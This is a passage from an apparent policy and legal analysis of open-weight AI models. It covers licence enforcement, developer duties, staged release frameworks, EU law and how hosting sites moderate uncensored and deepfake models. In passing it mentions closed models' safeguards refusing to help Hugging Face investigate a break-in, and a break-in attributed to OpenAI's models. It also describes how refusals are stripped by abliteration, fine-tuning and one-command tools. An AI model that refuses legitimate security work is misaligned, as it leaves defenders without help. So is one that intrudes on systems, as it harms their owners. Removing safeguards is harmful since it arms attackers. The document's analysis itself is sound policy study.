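Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions apply to a model. They call seven steps from the original model the "governance horizon", because from that point at least 80% of models lack the necessary evidence. Outsiders could judge only 38% of models one step from the original, and this figure matters more in practice because most derivatives are only a few steps away. The share rose somewhat over the next few steps before falling again.

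Licence terms seem to survive better in ordinary software than in fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages built on others with a strict open-source licence, and found that the average strictness of their terms fell at first but then levelled off. A software package normally lists the packages it depends on in a form that other programs can read. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but the restrictions carry over only if somebody writes them down again. The comparison is loose because depending on a package is different from altering a model, and the study measured the two in different ways.

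Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction missing from a model's page may still apply in law. If the programmer who fine-tuned GLM-5 on medical examples had left a ban on medical advice off the new model's page, the ban might still have applied, but the dosing firm could not easily have known about it.

### Can anyone own a model's weights?

Even a public restriction may be unenforceable. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that most open-weight licences have a weak legal basis because copyright probably does not protect the weights.

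Copyright matters because it binds even people who never agreed to a licence. Anyone who copies a programmer's copyrighted software without permission infringes the copyright. A licence gives permission on certain conditions, and American courts have let programmers sue people who copied software in breach of them. Without copyright, people don't need permission to copy, so they gain much less from a licence and lose much less if it ends.

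Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that weights qualify for copyright. First, American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine produced from a person's prompt, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. Second, copyright protects expression and excludes methods and processes. Weights are numbers used to turn an input into an output, which makes them look more like a method.

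Courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also consider whether a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. This looks unpromising because developers mostly collect other people's work in bulk, with little creative selection. Arguing that the weights contain copies of the data would also help the authors suing AI companies for copying it.

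A developer without copyright could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. People who download Llama from its official source must click to accept Meta's terms, but those who get a copy elsewhere may not have to. In the dosing example, the programmer might have accepted a contract with Z.ai that the firm and the clinic never saw.

Some contracts may be unenforceable even against people who signed them, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Since an influential 1996 decision, many courts have held that the parties' agreement is enough to distinguish a contract claim from a copyright claim. Other courts have recently become more willing to reject contracts that create a copyright-like right where none exists. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most likely to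 be rejected. A ban on giving medical advice is less like a copyright, so it might be enforceable, at least against someone who had agreed to it.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, consider it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings makes a developer the author of the weights. They also suggest that the weights could count as a compressed copy of the training data or as a new work derived from it. If so, some of the copyright might belong to the people who created the data, which would not help the developer enforce its policy.

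In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) agrees that copyright does not cover weights but argues that AI companies use contracts to get much of the control that copyright would give them. He wants courts to examine such contracts more closely before enforcing them. His examples are mostly agreements between AI companies and business customers, so they show how much a contract can achieve with a known customer but are less relevant to a stranger who has downloaded the weights.

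Chae and colleagues respond to doubts about enforcement by pointing to other ways of putting pressure on users. Downloaders could be required to acknowledge the policy, users could report violations, and hosting sites could remove offending models. Chae and colleagues have also drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with a usage policy attached. This version would remove the conflict between licence and policy that affects Qwen, but the developer would still need some legal right in the weights to enforce the licence against people who had not agreed to it.

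Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent applies to everyone, whatever model they use and whatever terms they accepted. Prosecutors would still have to find the offender, but unlike developers, they can obtain search warrants.

### Two military uses

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. Meta's usage policy banned military use, and the company said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

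Meta could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and an American company had no realistic prospect of enforcing a licence against a Chinese military institute. The use became public because the researchers described it in an academic paper. A military laboratory that published nothing could have done the same work without Meta learning of it. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, an exception to its own ban. The policy therefore had some effect on American contractors, which had reason to wait for permission, but no visible effect on the Chinese researchers.

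Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under a service contract and knew the customer well. It could see little of what happened on classified networks, but it could negotiate the terms. It insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. At the end of February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

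The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February. According to Newsweek, Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. He said a human makes the final decision.

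If a human approved the strike, it probably broke neither of Anthropic's two restrictions, even if Claude had helped to choose the target. To establish a breach, Anthropic would have needed to know how people in the chain of command used the model's answers, which it might not have learned even from a complete log of prompts.

The dispute nevertheless suggests that written terms can matter when the supplier cannot monitor compliance. A customer that planned to ignore the restrictions would have had little reason to fight over them. Large organisations have lawyers who take contracts seriously, and may fear that a supplier will cut them off or that an employee will reveal a breach.

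A government can also avoid the argument by choosing another model. In February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, with stated limits. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government can also run OpenAI's open-weight models, released under Apache 2.0, in isolated classified environments with "no usage policy to negotiate".

### California's 96-hour rule

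California has turned one kind of licence enforcement into a legal duty. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put a hidden mark in the output, so that others can identify and trace it. Henderson and Lemley quote the Act's licensing rules, under which a provider must require licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. If the provider discovers that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment postponed the Act's start to August 2026.

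The revocation rule largely meets the conditions for a coherent duty. The 96 hours begin only when the provider learns of the change. The provider can send a notice, and an inspector can compare the date of that notice with the date the provider learned of the change. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, it can also cut off the licensee at once.

Revoking a licence achieves less when the licensee has the weights. Suppose a programmer downloads an open image model, removes the marking feature and uploads the altered version on a Monday morning. If the developer notices that day, it has until Friday morning to revoke the licence, and it may know only the programmer's username. Thousands of people could have downloaded the altered model by then, and they may have no licence from the developer to revoke.

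Apache 2.0 describes its grant of rights as irrevocable, so a developer that used it for an image model might be unable to revoke the licence as the Act requires. A cautious developer would need a licence that ends if someone removes the mark. This could push developers towards custom licences, which programmers seldom pass on.

The Act has one clear advantage over a private licence. The law orders the licensee to stop, so government lawyers can ask a court to enforce that order without the developer's help, and the case need not depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The lawyers would still have to find the licensee. The Act would work better if providers had to occasionally test the most popular public derivatives of their models, since a provider that never tests them will seldom discover that someone has removed the mark.

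### What a policy can do without monitoring

A policy gives honest users notice of what the developer considers unsafe or unacceptable, but only if they read it. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) write that very few users read such terms and fewer still understand their legal implications. A hospital's purchasing department is more likely to read them than a student is. Developers could reach more people by putting the few most important restrictions in plain language at the top of the model's page.

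A usage policy also gives a provider grounds to stop serving a customer. Without one, a provider that closed a paying customer's account might face a claim for breach of contract. The policy lets the provider act on a complaint, a news report or a chance discovery, even if it never monitors the customer's traffic. An open-weight developer has less to withdraw, but it can close an offender's API account, if there is one, or refuse technical support.

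The most underrated use of a policy may be as evidence after something goes wrong. Suppose GLM-5 had come with a ban on medical advice. If the family of the dead patient sued the dosing firm, they could argue that the firm had read the ban and sold the product anyway. A court could treat this as evidence of carelessness without deciding whether Z.ai owned the weights or could have enforced its licence. The firm would have a better defence if it had downloaded a derivative whose page no longer included the ban.

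A usage policy can also be evidence against the developer. If Z.ai had banned medical advice and then ignored repeated complaints about dosing products, the policy would show that it had recognised the danger. A court should also give a ban little weight if the developer imposed it while advertising the model to hospitals. Otherwise developers could use long lists of forbidden uses to shift the blame to their customers while still profiting from those uses.

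## What can be asked of a developer once its weights are public?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, which fixed the problem for everyone who used the model. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Hugging Face was recording more than three million downloads a month when they wrote, and those copies will keep working whatever OpenAI later learns about the model.

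### What ends and what remains

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer cut off a user, force an update or recall the model. It can still do several useful things, and a law could require them.

The easiest thing to ask of a developer is that it keep an address for reports and read what arrives. Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, publishes open weights and invites outsiders to report security flaws. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out what researchers can expect in return and when the company will treat their work as authorised. Without that assurance, researchers who fear a lawsuit may not report what they find.

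A developer can also download the most popular public derivatives of its model and test them. If Z.ai found that a widely used derivative gave wrong drug doses, it could tell the uploader and the hub, publish an advisory, and release corrected weights if the error came from its original model. If it found that attackers could use the model to break into a certain kind of software, it could warn that software's maintainers.

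A developer can best use what it learns from one release before the next. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3*, so a fault that users reported in the older model could easily be present in the newer one. Z.ai could test for that fault before releasing the newer model's weights.

### Why a fix reaches only some users

Suppose Z.ai discovers that GLM-5 misreads decimal points in drug doses and publishes corrected weights. A software firm that runs the original model has to notice the announcement, download a very large file, repeat its own tests and replace the old copy.

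A firm that uses the programmer's medical derivative cannot simply install the corrected GLM-5, because that version lacks the medical training. The programmer would have to repeat the training on the corrected weights and publish the result, and the firm would then have to install it. If half of the programmers who make derivatives published corrected versions, and half of the firms using each derivative installed them, only a quarter of those firms would get the fix. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can therefore make many products fail in the same way.

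Fixes are least effective against deliberate misuse. Someone who uses a model for fraud because it rarely refuses will keep the old version. An advisory can even help attackers, since it describes a weakness in copies that others have not yet replaced. A developer should therefore normally warn large hosts and known business users privately before telling the public, as software companies often do.

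### The argument for acting before release

If a developer has little power after publishing its model's weights, a law can require more of it before publication, when the developer can still act and an inspector can check what it did.

The developer's first task is to test what a skilled user could turn the published model into. Tse and colleagues describe how a developer can imitate an attacker by removing the model's refusals and training it further on a dangerous subject, then measure what it can do. Ordinary tests may miss abilities that such training brings out. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the safeguarded model and the same model without its safeguards. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that this gap widens as models get larger.

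Before training, the developer can filter dangerous material, such as detailed information about pathogens, out of the data, so that the model has less of this knowledge for an attacker to unlock. The developer can also leave a wider safety margin by withholding the weights of a model that would be acceptable to offer through an API. And it can stage access, starting with a few vetted users and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

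### How long do safeguards last?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the least durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable such protections. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. The programmer who trained GLM-5 on harmless medical examples might have unknowingly made it more likely to help with a poisoning.

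Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effect of leading methods, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Filtering training data has done much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added protections after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though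 it also removed many harmless documents.

That is strong evidence, but it covers only small models and one subject. GLM-5 is about a hundred times larger, and Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They judge that filtering works best for whole areas of science and less well for narrow topics or general attitudes, such as a tendency to refuse. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool.

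Filtering is least promising for preventing cyberattacks, because breaking into software takes much the same knowledge as protecting it. A rule could reasonably require developers of very capable open models to filter biological data, but filtering should not exempt them from testing their models before release.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that turns these ideas into a procedure. It covers only open models near the frontier in dangerous fields, so it excludes most models on Hugging Face. It also leaves out the risk that humans lose control of a model, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

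Under the framework, a developer should judge four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth how much is tolerable. Releasing the same model could therefore be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next, if hospitals have fixed their software in the meantime.

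The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems through whatever channels it has |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and by hosting sites | Releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or offers an API while it considers publication |
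| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

An open model should leave the green zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues' reasons are that nobody controls where people run an open model and that publication gives it to every kind of attacker at once. An amateur does not need the skill to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done so and uploaded the result. The developer of a closed model can rate it with its filters and monitoring in place, but the developer of an open model has to rate the most dangerous version that somebody with ample resources could make.

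The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. It takes its red lines from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and calls for "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each of the four factors. Two honest developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. An inspector could check that a developer had considered each factor, but would struggle to show that its conclusion was wrong.

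The framework relies on indirect monitoring after release. A developer can study abuse of similar models served through APIs, test derivatives posted on public sites and join shared warning systems. Z.ai is unusually well placed to study abuse because it can see how people try to misuse its models through its own API. That evidence will be skewed, though, because careful attackers have good reason to download the weights instead. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do not give developers full visibility into how their models are used.

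If a published model turns out to be in the red zone, the framework can only recommend action by the wider ecosystem, such as hosting sites and companies that use the model. A developer should therefore also consider the combined effect of its releases, since each may add only a little risk, but the risk accumulates and no release can be undone.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had applied part of this approach three months earlier. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested, only those two did better on ExploitBench, which tests whether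 a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

On its page for the model, Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. That is a little surprising, because Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The company may have expected some progress, but less than it got. Either way, filtering the original training data again would not have helped, because all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base model.

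During the delay, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious requests and reserved the model's most sensitive features for these partners. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Wagner is not a neutral source, because Concordia AI works closely with Z.ai. Still, the precedent could make it easier for other developers to wait.

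*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then published the weights. Z.ai had already acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used them. The new refusals therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker, and most of the benefit of the delay depends on how defenders used the time.

Two weeks is a short time for that. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and some users install the repair much later. Z.ai's models had found more than 1,000 flaws that it rated critical or high. Maintainers may have repaired many of them before August, because the total includes flaws found by earlier GLM models. Even so, a fixed release date, though easier to announce, doesn't show whether anyone is safer. A developer that delays a release to help defenders should instead end the delay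 when a result is reached, such as maintainers having repaired a certain share of the serious flaws.

### How Meta and Thinking Machines decide

Meta went from closed to open more slowly. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in early August 2026 and promised five days later to open them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). It published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about ten weeks after the closed launch. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A developer can leave a safety margin by publishing only its weaker model.

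Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training and met the thresholds for release in the company's Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta published some results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report later, so outsiders could see the complete evidence only after the release could no longer be reversed. A rule about open weights could easily correct this by requiring developers to publish the full report before the weights.

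An earlier framework from April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, gives a fuller account of the method. Before an open release, Meta would train the model further in dangerous fields to estimate the most it could do, and would assume attackers able to retrain it. For cyberattacks, the first check was a set of simple hacking challenges with ten attempts at each. A model that scored below 75% in every category counted as "moderate or lower" risk. This is stricter than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 75% of the time:

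1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

A model that passed this threshold would face harder tests. Meta would rate it "high" risk if, for example, it could exploit a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3 might well have met that criterion.

The April framework also changed the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release", in the 2025 version, to "Deploy with mitigations", provided these reduced the risk to moderate or lower. For a model behind an API, the mitigations could include filters, limits on use and identity checks, but Meta could not enforce any of these after publishing the weights. If Meta applied its standard strictly, it could publish a high-risk model only with safeguards that withstand retraining. No such safeguards yet exist for cyberattacks, so the looser wording would still amount to a ban on publishing the weights. If Meta counted the model's refusals as enough, the change would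 seriously weaken the framework.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines published Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, and held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company judged whether either model would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave early access to four outside organisations, and made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests. These versions were no more useful for biological, chemical or cyber tasks than open models people could already download, so the company went ahead with the release.

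The comparison makes sense for a single release but less sense as a permanent rule. If every developer may publish a model 5% more dangerous than any already available, the limit will more than double after 15 such releases. A careless developer can also raise the limit for everyone else with a single release. Fixed thresholds such as Meta's avoid this drift, but they sometimes block a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

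Thinking Machines calls its approach a high-level framework, not a complete release standard. It has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should stop it. It suggests a useful intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights, so the company can monitor them and withdraw access. Outsiders have had limited material for checking the decision on Inkling. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the model's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

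Others want to make staged release a general practice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might one day supply some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would give the developer a list of recipients to warn, although one dishonest recipient could still leak the weights.

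### What European law can still require

Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model's weights must therefore still evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Some developers would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because their licences restrict large commercial users.

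Under the code of practice, signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. The code also lists filtering training data and delaying publication of the weights among the precautions a developer can take. It calls for safeguards that are robust against fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model.

If a model causes serious concern, Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products, but these definitions suggest what the words could mean for a model. Withdrawal is a measure "aiming to prevent" a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get the product back, take it out of service or disable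 it.

Z.ai could stop offering GLM-5 by deleting the model's page and closing its API. It could not make others delete the copies they offer, because the MIT licence allows them to distribute the model. The Commission would have to approach those hosts separately.

A recall order can require a developer only to attempt the recall. The word "aiming" allows this, and an order could require the developer to remove the official files, ask hubs to remove copies, write to every known business user, and publish the digital fingerprint of each file so that a company can check whether it has the model. The Commission could verify that Z.ai had done all this within a week, but it could not sensibly punish Z.ai for a copy still running on a stranger's computer.

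An order against a finished product would often protect people better. The firm that sells the dosing product has a list of customers, and a medical device authority can require it to recall the product even if the underlying model stays online forever.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a graded model

European law already places different duties on different publishers of software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software, but not medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product or when a severe incident affects its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a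 fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

Most of the Act's other duties begin in December 2027. The Act divides publishers into manufacturers, who supply software commercially, and "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free programs that companies use in their products. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the Act.

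| | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports exploited flaws | Yes | Yes, to the extent that it helps to develop the software |
| Reports severe incidents | Yes | Only if they affect systems it provides for development |
| Handles flaws | Must repair them during a support period, normally at least five years | Must have a policy for secure development and for handling flaws |
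| Can be fined | Yes | No |

Even a manufacturer only has to make a repair available and tell people about it, not ensure that every user installs it. It can offer and announce the repair without seeing how anyone uses the product.

The Act also deals with a gap in the medical device rules. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, will have to tell whoever maintains it. A similar rule for AI would require the dosing firm to tell Z.ai about a fault in GLM-5, and Z.ai could then warn other firms.

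It is less clear whether weights published on their own count as software under the Act, but lawmakers could copy its graded duties. A company that earns money from a very capable open model could have the full duties of reporting, repairing and warning. A university that publishes a research model could have a steward's duties, and a hobbyist could have none. The law would need a new definition of a reportable flaw. Anyone can remove an open model's refusals, so reporting each instance would be pointless. Instead, the definition should cover faults that harm people who use the model in good faith, such as wrong drug doses or a hidden instruction planted in the training data.

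### The case against heavier duties

Publishing weights has benefits that an API cannot fully provide. Researchers can study a model's internals and check a developer's claims. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, and a small country can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta has a commercial interest in that argument, which Patience describes as part of a strategy to get Meta's AI onto hardware it does not control. But the concern about concentrated control does not depend on Meta's motives.

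Heavy duties would also achieve little where a similar model is already available. If an attacker can download another model as capable as Inkling, blocking Inkling deprives the public of a useful tool and barely delays the attacker. This is a good reason to exempt models well behind the frontier, but a weaker one for exempting the first open model to reach a new level of capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and defenders could use much of that time.

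A third objection is that strict duties would move AI use to places that are harder to observe. Developers could publish from countries with weaker rules, and users could choose models from companies that test less. Gomes made a similar case against export controls. Restrictions have clearly redirected at least one legitimate user. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. Although this example concerns refusals by closed models, not duties on open ones, a security team facing an attack will use whatever model works.

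The objection is weakest for frontier developers. Training a model like GLM-5.3 takes a large company with offices, investors and business customers, which cannot easily publish under a false name. Such a company could still move its releases abroad, so countries would gain from agreeing on the same tests. The objection is strongest for derivatives, which one person can make on rented computers and upload anonymously. If every such person had to test whether a model could help make biological weapons before sharing it, even when they had only improved its Welsh, the rule would stop only the careful ones from publishing.

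## What can be asked of the sites that host models?

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's refusals by suppressing the internal signal that triggers them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, whose name did not mention cyberattacks. Another uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also remained available. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

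A hub can delete a file in seconds. It is much harder to decide which files to delete.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a photograph

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that models are among the hardest things websites have had to moderate. A model can contain content, much as a compressed file does. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal document, hosting the model is much like hosting the document. But a model is also a tool, and most of what it produces depends on the person using it.

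A hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what it could do. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Intent is the easiest to check, because the uploader often states it in the model's name or description. The hub needs outside evidence to learn about actual misuse, and tests and some foresight to judge potential misuse.

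The GLM-5.3 case shows a weakness of judging by intent: an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a more neutral name. Judging by potential would catch the renamed model, but also many others. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic got GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate set of tests the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the original model's restrictions, so a hub that judged strictly by potential would have to take down Z.ai's own page too.

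### How three sites have decided

Hugging Face had no rules for judging models when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had trained it on a collection of more than 130 million posts from a forum known for extreme racism, then used it to post there more than 30,000 times. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but disabling the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later blocked all downloads because they could not find a licence or access check that would limit the model to research.

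Hugging Face now has a content policy that covers models. It prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. The company has also enforced a rule set by others. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of the underlying software banned political activities. It later said that the rightsholder had asked for the removal, and it is still unclear whether Chinese officials were involved. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should enforce whatever terms a licence contains. This case supports them, since much of the world would treat the model as ordinary satire.

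GitHub has dealt with dual-use tools for longer. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Security researchers objected, because they routinely publish such code once a fix exists. GitHub then adopted a narrow rule aimed at attackers who use its own servers to deliver malware. It had been stricter with DeepNude, a program that turns photographs of women into fake nudes. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude but left a general face-swapping tool online. Several DeepNude copies were available on the site in late 2023, however. In 2024 GitHub banned projects that are designed for or promote the creation of intimate images without consent, a rule that again depends on a project's stated purpose.

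Civitai, a hub for image models, launched in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By late 2023 its rules banned suggestive images of real people, and a human had to review new images from any model marked as depicting a real person. But the site relied on uploaders to mark their own models. In 2024 it also introduced Vault, a storage feature that made the site's removals less effective by letting users keep a model after Civitai had deleted it from public view.

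### Counting deepfake models

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected data on every Civitai model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of the models were small add-ons to a larger image model. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of a person and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

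The researchers also compared Civitai with Hugging Face. They took 15,349 reasonably popular variants of two image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and used each variant's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person.

| | Variants examined | Meant to depict a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |

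About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, so they counted models rather than abusive images, and one download could lead to thousands of images or none.

The difference between the sites may partly reflect their rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai's rules at the time mainly covered the images on display, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with a modest portrait. Civitai did better where it looked for violations itself. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic pictures of children. Some uploaders may have disguised such models, but the result suggests that a site that looks for openly labelled ones can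 keep them out.

Under pressure from its card payment processors, Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025. Users had organised to save the models before they disappeared, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. That is far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder to find. But the ban also gave Hugging Face a problem it had mostly avoided. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokeswoman asked anyone who knew of such models to report them. She did not answer when asked whether Hugging Face was looking for them itself.

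### Counting models without safeguards

Counts of language models without safeguards vary with the method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms related to uncensoring, which also returns irrelevant models. Stokel-Walker's figure for July 2026, based on tags, is more than 6,500.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is more useful for judging removals, because it separates originals from copies. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had a language model sort 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies that could run on ordinary computers. No human checked the sorting, so the totals are approximate.

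That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but much of that comes from popular producers. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals that others copied about 1,800 times, or roughly nine times each. The remaining originals averaged about two copies.

Deleting an original from a hub therefore often leaves copies on other accounts. Some copies will also be on other sites, such as the model library of Ollama, a program for running models at home. Of the 1,643 applications 10a Labs found that use these models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

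Three accounts made 52% of the copies, which seems to give the hub an easier target. Hugging Face no longer shows one of them, Triangle104, which had published 936 of the copies. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but its data collection ended before the account disappeared, so the study did not measure the effect of the removal. Another of the three accounts had uploaded more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored copies, so closing it would mostly have removed harmless files.

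New originals are also easy to make. In November 2025 a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's safeguards with a single command, and production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Many users may only want a model that doesn't refuse reasonable questions. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

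### What a hub can do

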